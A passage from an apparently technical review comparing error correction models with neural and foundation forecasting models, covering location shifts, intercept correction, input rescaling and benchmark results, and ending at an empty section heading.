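With two days of data, the cointegrated model beat both alternatives by about 15%. With 16 days or more, the VAR in levels had enough data to estimate the dynamics itself, and restricting the number of relations no longer helped. Ziel and Arsova suspect numerical problems in the one-day results. The 15% is probably slightly overstated, because they chose the number of relations and lags that performed best on the same forecasts they report. They also averaged the errors over all eight steps, so the study does not show whether the gain was larger after 15 minutes or after two hours.

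A more recent study does report results by horizon. Casto (2025), in *Rethinking Portfolio Risk*, used a VECM to forecast the volatility of random portfolios of American stocks and compared it with the standard method, which calculates volatility from the sample covariance matrix of past returns. For portfolios of 80 stocks, the average percentage errors were:

| Horizon | VECM | Covariance matrix | VECM's advantage (points) |
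|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 46.6% | 125.2% | 78.7 |
| 10 minutes | 37.4% | 89.2% | 51.9 |
| 30 minutes | 50.7% | 79.0% | 28.3 |
| 90 minutes | 70.5% | 62.3% | −8.2 |
| 5 days | 58.2% | 105.8% | 47.6 |
| 10 days | 44.9% | 77.5% | 32.5 |
| 30 days | 41.8% | 65.0% | 23.2 |
| 90 days | 41.7% | 61.0% | 19.3 |

The advantage narrows as the horizon lengthens, as Christoffersen and Diebold's result would suggest, but there are other possible reasons. Casto argues that cointegration is more fragile at longer horizons. That fits the daily data, where the share of stocks whose volatility tests as cointegrated with market volatility falls from 100% at 5 days to 84% at 90 days. It does not fit the minute data, where the VECM loses at 90 minutes even though every stock still passes the test.

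Instability is a more likely cause there. The model assumes 79 long-run relations among 80 stocks and uses 1,000 observations to estimate how each stock responds to each relation. Casto replaced any forecast that exceeded three times recent volatility, which happened in 11 of 100 portfolios at 90 minutes and in at most two at the shorter intraday horizons.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the long-run relations, because the VECM responds to recent changes in volatility while the covariance matrix gives a static forecast. A VAR in changes would also respond to recent changes, and might have achieved much of the same gain.

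Smeekes and Wijler (2019), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, compare seven methods that keep the long-run relations with four that first convert the data to changes. Several of the methods come in matching pairs, such as a VECM and a VAR in changes. The forecasts cover eight monthly American series, four of them price indexes, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months, and use ten-year estimation windows.

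At one month, few differences between methods were significant, and no method clearly beat a simple model of each series' own past. At 12 months the methods differed more, but not according to whether they used cointegration. For income, sales and industrial production, methods with cointegration had no advantage over those without it, or the reverse. For employment, the best method was a VAR in changes with added factors that summarize the whole dataset. For the price indexes, equations for one series at a time did well with or without the long-run terms. Smeekes and Wijler find the evidence inconclusive on whether cointegration matters for forecasting.

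The database's official classification treats price indexes as series that need differencing twice, but methods that differenced them only once forecast three of the price series substantially better at 12 months. This fits Christoffersen and Diebold's argument that imposing the right number of unit roots is what matters at long horizons.

The lack of a cointegration effect is harder to interpret, because Smeekes and Wijler scored each series separately, not the gaps between them. In a large dataset, many long-run relations may also be irrelevant to the series of interest. *Determination of the effective cointegration rank in high-dimensional time-series predictive regressions* (Fang, Gao and Tsay, 2023) addresses this problem by keeping only the relations that help to predict that series.

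### What a fair contest with a network must score

A comparison of an ECM with a network should report each horizon separately and relate it to the half-life of the gap. Polish gasoline prices close about 8% of a gap each week, so even knowing the reversion exactly would reduce the squared error of a one-week-ahead forecast of the gap by only about 4%. A tie at that horizon would therefore be very little evidence of whether the network had learned the relation.

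The contest should score both the prices and the gap. Scoring the gap alone would favor forecaster A, who was wrong about both prices by the same amount. The weights that define the gap should come from theory or from data before the test period, so that they aren't fitted to the outcomes. It would also help to report results separately for forecasts made when the gap was large, since the models should hardly differ when it is near zero. If the models produce probability forecasts, the contest should score joint paths for the two prices, because separate ranges don't show whether the prices stay together.

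The comparison should also include a VAR in changes, which leaves out the long-run relation. A network trained on price levels may wrongly forecast that a wandering price will return toward its average in the training data, as Engle and Yoo's VAR in levels did. An ECM would then beat the network at long horizons even if the long-run relation contributed nothing. If the VAR in changes beats the network by the same margin as the ECM does, the network is losing because it mishandles the trend.

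## What happens when the long-run relation moves

An ECM forecasts well only while the long-run relation stays where it was when the forecaster estimated it. Econometricians use the term "location shift" for a lasting change in the level to which a series or gap reverts, such as a permanent rise in filling stations' markup.

### The bias after a location shift

Let $y_t$ be the gap between two prices. A model estimated before the shift forecasts

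$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu_{old} + \rho^h\,(y_T - \mu_{old})$$

but the gap now tends toward the new level, so the average outcome is

$$\mu_{new} + \rho^h\,(y_T - \mu_{new})$$

Subtracting the forecast from the average outcome gives the bias:

$$(1-\rho^h)(\mu_{new} - \mu_{old})$$

Each forecast starts from the latest value, $y_T$, and reverts toward the old level. With $\rho = 0.8$ and a shift of 5, it is therefore too low by 1.0 on average one step ahead and by about 4.5 ten steps ahead. This bias does not depend on $y_T$, so it is as large years after the shift as in the first period.

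The no-change forecast has a bias of $(1-\rho^h)(\mu_{new} - y_T)$, which depends on how far the gap still has to move. Immediately after the shift, the gap is on average still at its old level, so this bias equals that of the error correction model. Once the gap has settled at the new level, the no-change forecast has no bias.

Once the gap has settled after a shift, the outdated model has a larger mean squared error than the no-change forecast at every horizon if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the gap. Compared with the best possible forecast, the outdated model adds $(1-\rho^h)^2(\mu_{new}-\mu_{old})^2$ to the mean squared error, and the no-change forecast adds $(1-\rho^h)^2\,V$, where $V$ is the variance of the gap around its level. Both terms share the factor $(1-\rho^h)^2$, so the comparison depends only on whether the squared shift exceeds $V$. With $\rho = 0.8$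 and shocks of variance 1, the standard deviation of the gap is 1.67, and a shift of 5 is three times as large.

### Clements and Hendry's account of forecast failure

Large economic models have repeatedly made poor forecasts for years at a time, and in the 1990s Michael Clements and David Hendry investigated why. They split the forecast error into its possible sources, such as omitted variables, poor estimates, bad data and changes in each parameter, and asked which could make a model forecast much worse than it fitted the past. They concluded that the main cause is a shift in a level, above all in the equilibrium mean.

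After a location shift, all the errors have the same sign. Other changes do less damage because their effects average out. Suppose the adjustment speed falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the level stays the same. When the gap is 5 above its level, the model forecasts a correction that is 0.5 too large, and when the gap is 5 below, it errs by 0.5 in the other direction.

Equilibrium means can also shift by large amounts. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) takes 1.5% as a typical quarterly shock. Doubling an economy's growth rate from 2.5% to 5% a year changes quarterly growth by only 0.4 times the typical shock, but an equilibrium mean can plausibly shift by three to ten times that shock.

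Clements and Hendry prefer the name "equilibrium correction" to "error correction" because the model corrects toward the equilibrium written into its equation, and when the true equilibrium shifts, that correction increases the forecast errors. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) describes the system as converging back to its old equilibrium regardless of where the new data are. Models without cointegration can have the same weakness. Hendry counts ordinary regressions and most VARs in the same class because they also have a fixed long-run level built into their coefficients.

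### British money demand after 1984

The best-documented case concerns M1, a measure of money that consists mainly of cash and current accounts. Hendry and Grayham Mizon had modeled how much of it people in Britain wanted to hold. In Hendry's version, the equilibrium error is

$$m - p - i + 7.3\,R + 5.6\,\Delta p$$

where $m$, $p$ and $i$ are the logarithms of money, prices and real spending, and $R$ is the interest rate on three-month loans to local authorities. Current accounts paid no interest, so $R$ measured what people gave up by keeping money in them. A rise of one percentage point in $R$ lowered the long-run demand for money by about 7%.

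The Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on these accounts. It also made banks report interest payments to the tax authorities, so people who had avoided tax on savings interest lost a reason to keep their money elsewhere. Deposits moved into current accounts. The cost of holding money was now $R$ minus the interest rate on the account, and that interest rate averaged about 7.2% over the next five years. The old equation left it out, so its equilibrium mean was out of date by 7.3 × 0.072, or about 0.525. This meant people wanted to hold roughly 70% more money than the equation implied.

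Each quarter, about a tenth of any gap closed, so the bias formula gives an error of about 5.3 percentage points in each quarter's growth. Hendry compared the model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts with what happened in the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989. On average, the forecasts of growth in real money were 4.4 points too low. The model forecast a large fall in money holdings during their largest sustained rise on record. The shift took hold only about a year into the test, so the formula's error applies to 16 of the 20 quarters. That gives an average of 4.2 points, close to the actual error.

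When Hendry replaced $R$ with the correct cost of holding money, the same equation had an average error of 0.06 points, and its root mean squared error fell from 4.9 to 1.14. Both sets of forecasts use the actual interest rate and inflation for the quarter being forecast, which no one would have known in advance. When the correct model also forecast those two values, its root mean squared error rose to 1.59.

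The correct model also depends on knowing how fast people noticed the new accounts. Castle and colleagues estimated a learning curve with about 60% of the adjustment in the first year and nearly all of it within two. They found that an economist estimating the curve at the time would have got absurd values in early 1985 but usable ones by the second quarter. Including the usable estimates cut the error of forecasts up to two years ahead by 55%. This is encouraging, although the economist would have had to choose the right kind of curve with only a few quarters of data.

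A similar repair for American M1 did not last. *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A.* (1992), by Yoshihisa Baba, Hendry and Ross Starr, used a learning adjustment to restore a stable equation. *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1* (1998) replicates the results for the original period but finds that the model breaks down completely over longer ones. According to the 1998 paper, the learning adjustment makes money demand look less sensitive to interest rates than it is.

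### Intercept correction and differencing

An economist who can't identify the cause of a shift can still react to the forecast errors. The simplest method is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$ and a shift of 5, the latest error averages 1.0. Adding 1.0 to the intercept raises the level the model reverts to by 1.0/0.2 = 5, the size of the shift.

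The latest error is also partly noise. It equals the bias plus the last shock, so the corrected forecast has an error of

$$\varepsilon_{T+1} - \varepsilon_T$$

and its variance is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Averaging the last $k$ errors lowers this to $\sigma^2(1 + 1/k)$, but the correction then reacts more slowly to a new shift.

Differencing the fitted model removes the outdated level altogether. The forecaster estimates the ECM as usual and then subtracts last period's equation from this period's. For an ECM without extra lags, this gives

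$$\Delta y_{T+1} = \Delta y_T - \lambda\,\Delta z_T + \varepsilon_{T+1} - \varepsilon_T$$

where $z_T$ is the equilibrium error. The equation has no constant and no equilibrium mean, so a past shift in either can't bias it. It forecasts that last period's growth will continue, adjusted for the latest change in the gap. The noise again doubles. For a single series with one lag, differencing and a correction by the latest error give identical forecasts.

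Hendry tried this on British money, along with two rules that use no economic theory. The figures are percentage points of quarterly growth.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Same growth as last quarter | 0.0 | 2.25 |
| Average growth over four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Correct model | 0.06 | 1.14 |
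| Correct model, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |

Differencing made the old model usable again, but the last two rows show how much it increases the error when it is unnecessary. In theory, doubling the noise variance should raise the root mean squared error by a factor of 1.41, but here it rose by a factor of 1.57.

The two theory-free rules beat the old model easily. According to Hendry, this is because last quarter's growth already reflects every shift that has happened and every variable the economist left out, and using it requires no estimation. But it also includes last quarter's noise. Averaging growth over four quarters reduced that noise enough for the rule to forecast as well as the differenced ECM, so the case for keeping the long-run relation in a differenced model looks fairly weak in this example.

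Like the ECM, all such devices miss a shift that comes after the forecast is made. They differ only in how quickly they recover.

### Shorter windows and smoothed levels

Another option is to re-estimate the model on recent data only. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe this as a general remedy, using windows that are shorter or adapt to the data. The difficulty arises while the window contains data from both regimes. Ten periods after the gap has settled at a new level, a 40-period average has moved only a quarter of the way there.

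A shift in the long-run relation also lowers the estimated adjustment speed, because a gap that stays away from its old level has the same effect on the regression as a gap that never closes. When Castle and colleagues added the later years to the sample for British money, the estimated speed fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The forecasts tracked the data better, but only because the model's pull toward the long-run relation had weakened. A window that starts after the shift avoids this problem but leaves few observations, and short windows gave poor estimates of the reversion speed for exchange rates.

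A forecaster can instead keep the long-run weights and the adjustment speed from the full sample and update only the level. In *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022) point out that naive forecasts are estimates of the long-run relation made from very recent data. In the example above, using the latest gap as the new level leaves nothing to correct and gives the no-change forecast, while using the average gap over the whole sample gives the ordinary ECM. Martinez and colleagues smooth over several recent values, which adapts almost as quickly as the naive forecasts but with less noise, especially at long horizons. They report that this greatly reduced persistent errors in forecasts of British productivity and ten-year US Treasury yields.

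The table gives the mean squared errors for $\rho = 0.8$ and shocks of variance 1, when the adjustment speed is known and all the values used to update the model come from after the gap has settled.

| Forecast | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| New level known | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Old level, after a shift of 5 | 2.00 | 22.67 |
| Old level, after a shift of 10 | 5.00 | 82.42 |
| Correction by the latest error, or differencing | 2.00 | 22.67 |
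| Correction by the average of four errors | 1.25 | 7.73 |
| No-change | 1.11 | 4.96 |
| Level from the last 10 values | 1.06 | 3.95 |
| Level from the last 20 values | 1.04 | 3.52 |

After a shift of 5, correcting the one-step forecast by a single error is no better than leaving it alone, because the bias of 1.0 happens to equal the standard deviation of the shock that the correction adds as noise. For British money the bias was about four times the size of a typical shock, so the correction removed much more error than it added. The noise does much more harm at ten steps, because the model carries a single shock into every later step as if the level had changed permanently.

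The last two rows of the table look better than they would in practice, since a forecaster would have to wait until the gap had settled and then another 10 or 20 periods to get those results. One period after a shift of 5, the gap has moved by only 1 on average. The no-change forecast is then still 0.8 too low one step ahead, while the forecast corrected by the latest error is already unbiased. The best method therefore depends on how recent the shift is, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

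### Why a network might adapt, and why it might not

After training, a network's weights are fixed, like an ECM's coefficients. If the network has learned that a gap of 1 złoty is normal, it will keep forecasting a return to 1 złoty after the normal gap has moved to 1.50. A transformer's attention weights do change with each input window, but Chen and Wang point out that this alone does not describe how the underlying process changes.

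Rescaling each input window makes the level depend only on data in that window, much as in the last two rows of the table, so a shift older than the window can't bias it. But rescaling may also make the network lose the relation between the two prices.

A network that takes the whole window as input could also learn to treat an old gap differently from a new one, whereas a simple linear ECM must forecast the same correction for both. The difference matters because, if a fifth of a gap closes each period, a gap of 5 should shrink to about 0.3 in twelve periods. If it is still 5, the long-run level has very probably moved. The network would need to be trained on enough such shifts, and a single economic record contains few. Econometric models with explicit breaks or drifting parameters can be used to make the same inference.

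### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) finds that econometric models, machine learning methods, professional forecasters and official institutions all missed the high American inflation of 2021. Consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93%. The professional forecasters' median averaged 3.89% over the year's surveys, even though they updated it during the year. A simple time series model, fitted to the full record and run from December 2020, predicted about 3.5%.

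Stevanović argues that the form of the model mattered less than the data used to fit it. Decades of low and stable inflation dominated the samples, so the estimates reflected that period. Either re-estimating the simple model on data from 1973–1980 or correcting its intercept brought its forecasts much closer to the outcome. The intercept correction raised the average forecast to 6.83%. It could not use recent errors because the shift had not happened yet, so Stevanović used the model's errors from 1978 and 1979.

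The near-perfect match is partly due to hindsight. Stevanović points to warning signs visible by December 2020, such as strained supply chains and rising commodity prices. But someone who had applied the 1970s correction after every earlier warning would presumably have overpredicted inflation several times, and we can't tell how often from a single episode.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares forecasts for March 2022, when inflation peaked at 8.98%. The forecasts were made three months earlier, using only the data available then. The no-change forecast was 0.42 points too low, and a mean-reverting model with one lag missed by 0.73 points. Two machine learning methods did worse, with a random forest missing by 1.69 points and a support vector machine by 2.53. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't forecast inflation higher than any in its training data. However, neither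 machine learning method is a neural network. Choosing the month of the peak also puts every model that predicts a return to normal at a disadvantage, because a forecast of falling inflation would have been right a few months later.

The models rank differently in the recovery from the shock. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares an adaptive machine learning method, which uses the prices of individual goods, with a seasonal ARIMA model of overall inflation. Before 2020 the ARIMA model was more accurate at every horizon. Afterwards the machine learning method was more accurate at 23 of 24 horizons, by up to about 40% at the longest. Neither predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, but the machine learning method better predicted how inflation would come down. It also used much more detailed data, which may explain part of its advantage.

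### Simulated breaks

Simulations can isolate the effect of a shift. The software described in *SynForecast* (2026) can generate the same series with and without a shift in level, so any difference in forecast accuracy comes from the shift.

The paper's main experiments forecast real series and include NHITS, a neural network related to N-BEATS. Its input contained only as many past values as it had to forecast. This excluded older shifts, but also other information that may be useful. For weekly data the input covered 13 weeks, so it left out the same week a year earlier. Across five data frequencies, each with a short and a long history, a statistical method was more accurate than both NHITS and a tree-based method in nine of ten cases.

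Pretrained networks can also forecast a reversion that doesn't happen. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulates a series that rises and then levels off. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, all three foundation models tested at that range forecast a decline, although the series stays flat. A no-change forecast would have had no bias on the flat stretch. On 101 real macroeconomic series observed after the models' documented training data ended, TimesFM-3 did not differ significantly from the classical methods in accuracy, so whatever it had learned about shifts from its large training set gave it no clear advantage there.

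## Whether neural forecasters pick up the pull toward equilibrium

A network that can represent an error correction model will learn one only if its input shows how far apart the series are, which it often does not. Some neural forecasters take one series at a time, and others convert prices to changes or rescale each series separately. The input window may also be too short to show what gap is normal. Even when a second series contains useful information, foundation models have made surprisingly little use of it in tests.

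### One series at a time

Chen and Wang explain that PatchTST, a well-known transformer, uses the same weights for every series but forecasts each from its own history alone. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that all versions of Google's TimesFM up to 2.5 also forecast each series from only its own history.

In the earlier example of two prices, the best possible forecast from past retail prices alone improved on the no-change forecast by only about a fifth as much as the ECM did, whether one, five or twenty steps ahead.

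Leaving out the other series can still be sensible, because getting a fifth of the advantage is better than trying to get all of it with poor estimates. Chen and Wang point out that leaving them out may reduce overfitting in some settings.

### What differencing and rescaling remove

Many forecasters convert series to changes before fitting a model, which loses the levels. *ARMA Cell* (2022) considers ECMs more suitable than ARIMA models for cointegrated series for this reason. However, a long window of changes retains part of the information. Adding up the changes in both prices shows how the gap has moved since the window began, but not how large it was at the start.

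Rescaling has a similar effect and is now more common in neural forecasting. In the best-known version, reversible instance normalization (RevIN), each value in the window becomes

$$\tilde y_t = \frac{y_t - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the window's average and $s$ its standard deviation. A final step converts the forecast back. With several series, each usually has its own $m$ and $s$.

Suppose the long-run relation puts the retail price exactly 1 złoty above the wholesale price. Here are two windows of four weeks with the same wholesale prices:

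| Week | Wholesale | Retail, window A | Retail, window B | Each series after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 5.20 | 5.70 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 5.10 | 5.60 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 5.30 | 5.80 | 1.16 |

In window A the equilibrium error is zero. In window B it is 0.50, and at the Polish adjustment speed of 8% a week, an ECM would forecast that it shrinks by about 0.24 within eight weeks. After rescaling, the two windows are identical, so the network gives the same output for both. Adding back the averages, 5.15 and 5.65, puts the two retail forecasts 0.50 apart at every horizon. The network therefore can't forecast any correction in window B that it doesn't also forecast in window A.

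Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove a general version of this for linear models of a single series. After rescaling, the forecast is

$$\hat y = m + \sum_i a_i\,(y_i - m) + b\,s$$

and the weights on the past values, including those that enter through $m$, always add up to one. Raising every value in the window by 1 thus raises the forecast by exactly 1. Now take a series that reverts to 100 with $\rho = 0.8$ and has stood at 110 for the whole window. The right forecast is 108. The rescaled model forecasts 110 whatever its weights are, because every $y_i - m$ is zero and so is $s$.

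The same limitation applies to any network, linear or not, that receives only the rescaled values, because shifting the whole window leaves those values unchanged. With two series, raising all the retail prices by 1 must raise such a network's retail forecast by 1, and raising all the wholesale prices by 1 must leave it unchanged. In the ECM for Polish gasoline, the same two changes raise the retail forecast by 0.92 and 0.081, respectively.

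Rescaling is popular because it often helps a lot. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained one version of PatchTST with RevIN and another with data scaled by the average and standard deviation of the whole training set, which preserves differences in level. They tested both versions on later dates and on meters or sensors that were not in the training data. In forecasts of electricity use 24 steps ahead from a window of 168, RevIN cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 for meters that were not in the training data and from 20.56 to 8.52 for those that were. On road traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12% to 19%, depending on the window and horizon.

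The traffic sensors differed little from each other or over time, so there was little for rescaling to correct. Berthelier and colleagues also point out that rescaling discards context that may be useful for prediction. In their example, a series stops rising at a ceiling. Two windows with the same shape, one far below the ceiling and one close to it, look alike after rescaling but continue differently. An equilibrium error is the same kind of context. Some designs feed the averages and spreads back into the network, but Berthelier and colleagues know of no simple way to do this in every architecture.

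Newer multivariate models still rescale each series separately. TimesFM-3, for example, does this before combining information across series at every time step. Jain and Sen report that combining the information improves the model's benchmark rank, so the rescaled series evidently retain useful information about each other. With a long enough window, they could also retain a lot of information about the equilibrium error.

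### How long the window has to be

A gap of 0.50 can easily stay near that level throughout a four-week window. In a two-year window, a gap with a half-life of eight weeks would open and close many times, so its average would be a fairly good estimate of the normal level. A network could then compare the latest gap with that average, even after differencing or subtracting each series' mean.

How well this can work depends on the number of half-lives in the window, $n$. Suppose the network has the path of the gap up to an unknown constant, and the speed of reversion is known. The best estimate of the normal level is a weighted average of the window, whose error variance is approximately $2V/(2+0.693n)$, where $V$ is the variance of the gap and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The share of the ECM's advantage over the no-change forecast that remains attainable is therefore

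$$\frac{0.693\,n}{0.693\,n+2}$$

The same share applies at every horizon.

| Window | Half-life | Half-lives in window | Attainable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 weeks | 8 weeks (Polish gasoline) | 26 | 90% |
| 180 months | 3 years (a real exchange rate) | 5 | 63% |
| 1,000 trading days | 3 years | 1.3 | 31% |
| 512 trading days | 3 years | 0.7 | 19% |

The last two windows come from practice. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies nine foundation models to daily financial data. Eight receive 1,000 days of history, and the ninth, TTM, accepts at most 512. Monthly data would be better for slow reversion, since 1,000 months cover 83 years, if the record goes back that far.

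These shares are upper limits because a real network must also infer the speed of reversion, and dividing each series by its own spread obscures the relative size of their movements. An econometrician who estimates the normal gap from the same short window faces the same limit. The ECM can do better when its constant comes from a longer record or from theory. A network without rescaling can also do better, because it can store the normal markup in its weights, but a stored markup can go out of date, as the previous section showed.

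### Three things called a mean

Papers on neural forecasting often report that models "revert to the mean", but the phrase can mean different things. Suppose wholesale gasoline has fallen from 5.00 to 4.00 złoty over the past few months, while retail gasoline costs 5.50 and has averaged 5.80 over the input window.

| Meaning of "mean" | Value | Relation to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past window | 5.80 | Pulls the forecast up |
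| Level implied by the wholesale price | 5.11 | Pulls the forecast down |
| Average of the possible prices next week | 5.47 | Is the ECM's forecast |

A neural forecaster is error-correcting only if it pulls its forecasts toward the level implied by the wholesale price. When the retail price is above that level but below its average over the input window, it should fall, but a model that pulls its forecasts toward the window's average would predict a rise.

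Yu and colleagues show that the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, determines which summary of the possible futures a network tends to output. Suppose next month's price will be 5.50 with a probability of 40%, 5.40 with 25% and 5.00 with 35%. A network trained with squared error tends to forecast the mean, 5.30, and one trained with absolute error tends to forecast the median, 5.40. Training with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, teaches the network to give a probability to each range of values, so its forecast can be the most likely price, 5.50.

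Yu and colleagues tested TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos on a series that takes only the values 0 and 1. The three models gave similar forecasts when the series switched in a regular pattern, but their forecasts differed when it switched at random. TimesFM, trained on squared error, moved toward 0.5. Chronos-Bolt, trained on a form of absolute error, moved toward the median, which in this case can be any value from 0 to 1. Chronos, trained with cross-entropy, still chose 0 or 1.

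When a neural forecaster regresses to the mean by predicting the average of possible futures, this isn't evidence of error correction, nor is it necessarily a fault. An ECM fitted by least squares also predicts this average, which is the best forecast under mean squared error. For a random walk, the average is the latest value, so a network can predict it exactly without forecasting any reversion. If shocks are symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so the choice between squared and absolute error hardly matters.

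### SimpleTimeBench

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation models on series simple enough that the ideal forecast is known. Its test suite, SimpleTimeBench, has 28 generating processes: four trends, nine periodic patterns, nine kinds of independent noise, and six processes with memory or sudden jumps, including the random walk. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto received 208 values and forecast the next 48 without retraining.

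On the trending and periodic series, the forecasts leaned toward the average of the past window. Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured how often a forecast erred toward that average, for instance by being too low when the series had risen above it. Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Moirai 0.80 and Toto 0.66, where the ideal is 0.5.

These scores ignore the size of each miss. On straight-line trends, Chronos-2 missed toward the average 98% of the time, but its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the average. The bias toward the average is a problem with exponential growth, where Chronos-2's error was 24% of the error from forecasting the average and the outcomes were 1.31 times as far from the average as the forecasts were.

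Ghoroghchian and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues for earlier evidence of "implicit mean-reverting biases", although one paper measures a pull toward the past average and the other is about the average of possible futures. Neither measures a pull toward a level that another series implies.

Another part of SimpleTimeBench comes closer to testing for this pull because it adds a second series, a copy of the first that runs 48 steps ahead. The copy's last 48 values are exactly the ones to forecast, so on random walks a model that used them would have an error of zero. Adding the copy lowered Chronos-2's error on random walks only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the no-change forecast.

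Moirai and Toto did far worse with the indicator than without it, with relative errors of about 5. They did almost as badly when the second series was an unrelated random walk. On another process, in which series stay constant between jumps, the two models' relative errors with a second series were identical to two decimals. Two separately developed models are unlikely to fail so similarly, so the cause may be how the test handled their input or output. Their results are therefore harder to trust than the result for Chronos-2.

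When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a second series that copied the first without any lead, and filled in the copy's future values, the model reproduced those values almost perfectly. Its difficulty therefore seems to be matching values at different dates. An ECM mainly compares two prices at the same date, which may be easier for a model that alternates between attention along time and attention across series. So its failure to copy values from 48 steps earlier doesn't show that Chronos-2 would miss an equilibrium error.

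Neural forecasters do well on benchmark averages, but the benchmarks are a weak test of whether they pick up the pull toward equilibrium. On the GIFT-Eval datasets with several series, letting the models use the other series lowered Chronos-2's scaled error from 0.81 to 0.77 and Toto's from 0.73 to 0.72, and left Moirai's at 0.93. Ghoroghchian and colleagues acknowledge that the other series in these datasets may contain little useful information.

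### A river with an upstream gauge

In a test on real data, the second series clearly matters. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the hourly flow of the Delaware River at Trenton, New Jersey, up to 14 hours ahead. A gauge at Montague, about 100 miles upstream, registers changes in flow roughly 14 hours earlier. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, an 840-parameter linear model they trained on the river's record. Toner and Darlow prove that, for a single series, DLinear can express the same forecasts as ordinary linear regression, with no rescaling to remove the level.

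| Error measure | DLinear, Trenton only | DLinear, both gauges | Chronos-2, Trenton only | Chronos-2, both gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled absolute error | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Percentage error | 7.16% | 6.07% | 6.05% | 5.88% |
| Mean squared error (millions) | 12.8 | 6.05 | 8.99 | 8.05 |

Adding the upstream gauge cut DLinear's scaled error by 24.2% and Chronos-2's by 5.9%. Their scaled errors ended up nearly equal because Chronos-2 had been much better without the gauge. Chronos-2 kept a small lead in percentage error, but DLinear did 25% better on squared error, which gives the most weight to large misses. Plots of the highest peak in the test period are consistent with the squared error result, since DLinear's forecast rises with the upstream surge while Chronos-2's is late and too low.

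In a second comparison, both models received an artificial series containing Nvidia's share price 16 days ahead, so their input included the values they had to forecast. DLinear's scaled error fell by 62%, from 11.29 to 4.29, while Chronos-2's fell by only 6.3%, from 10.56 to 9.90.

DLinear was trained on each dataset, so it could learn the lag, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from its input window. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between DLinear and Chronos-2 without further training, but it doesn't show what Chronos-2 could learn if it were also trained on each dataset.

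### What fine-tuning repaired

Ghoroghchian and colleagues therefore continued training Chronos-2 on simulated series, up to 100,000 for each process. Training on exponential series alone improved its percentage error on them by more than half. Rescaling had not made exponential growth impossible to forecast, as one might have suspected. (The curvature of an exponential series is visible within the window, whereas a constant gap between two series is not.)

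Training on noise and random processes with leading indicators also helped. The relative error on random walks fell from 1.02 to 0.77, and the median improvement across 15 processes was about 25%, so the architecture can learn to use a leading indicator. The error remained far above the zero that copying the indicator would give, though the validation error was still falling when training ended.

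Training on all of SimpleTimeBench at once achieved much less. In the tests with leading indicators, the typical improvement over the no-change forecast was under 2%, even though this run was much longer and had almost stopped improving. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't learn so many basic patterns together. But they tried only one model and one training recipe in these experiments, and they concede that longer training or other settings might help. The narrower experiment is more relevant to a forecaster with one pair of prices, and its result is fairly encouraging.

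### Changing one parameter at a time

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on series generated with the same random shocks but with one parameter of the process changed, so any difference in the forecasts must come from that parameter. They did this for six processes, using 200 past values, 200 forecast steps and 50 sets of shocks.

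One process was the simple mean-reverting series with a long-run level of zero and persistence values between −0.5 and 0.98. For every value except 0.98, both models' forecasts were nearly flat lines close to zero. Jander and colleagues fitted a persistence coefficient to each forecast path and usually got a higher value than in the input. They conclude that both models tend to overestimate persistence and recommend avoiding both for such series.

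That advice is too harsh. If the persistence is 0.6 and the latest value is 2, the correct forecasts are 1.2, 0.72, 0.43 and so on, reaching practically zero after ten steps. The other 190 steps should be flat, but a real network's output has tiny, smooth ripples there. These raise the fitted coefficient while adding almost nothing to the forecast error. The coefficients were closer to the truth at high persistence, which matters most for slow economic adjustment.

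A similar problem affects the random walk with drift, where TimesFM-2.5 underestimated the drift and Chronos-2 came closer to the drift in the input window. The largest drift was 0.05 per step, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 1. A drift estimated from 200 steps therefore has a standard error of about 0.07, so most of the apparent drift in a window is noise. Shrinking the estimate toward zero, as TimesFM-2.5 did, may well give better forecasts.

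The result for regular reversals, where a trend changes direction after a fixed number of steps, seems more informative. TimesFM-2.5 began to lose the pattern when each phase lasted 25 steps, and Chronos-2 when it lasted 50. At 50 steps, the window contained only four phases. Jander and colleagues can't tell whether the length of the phases or their small number caused the failure. If the small number did, slow error correction would pose the same difficulty, since a window may contain only a few complete corrections.

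### A test with a cointegrated pair

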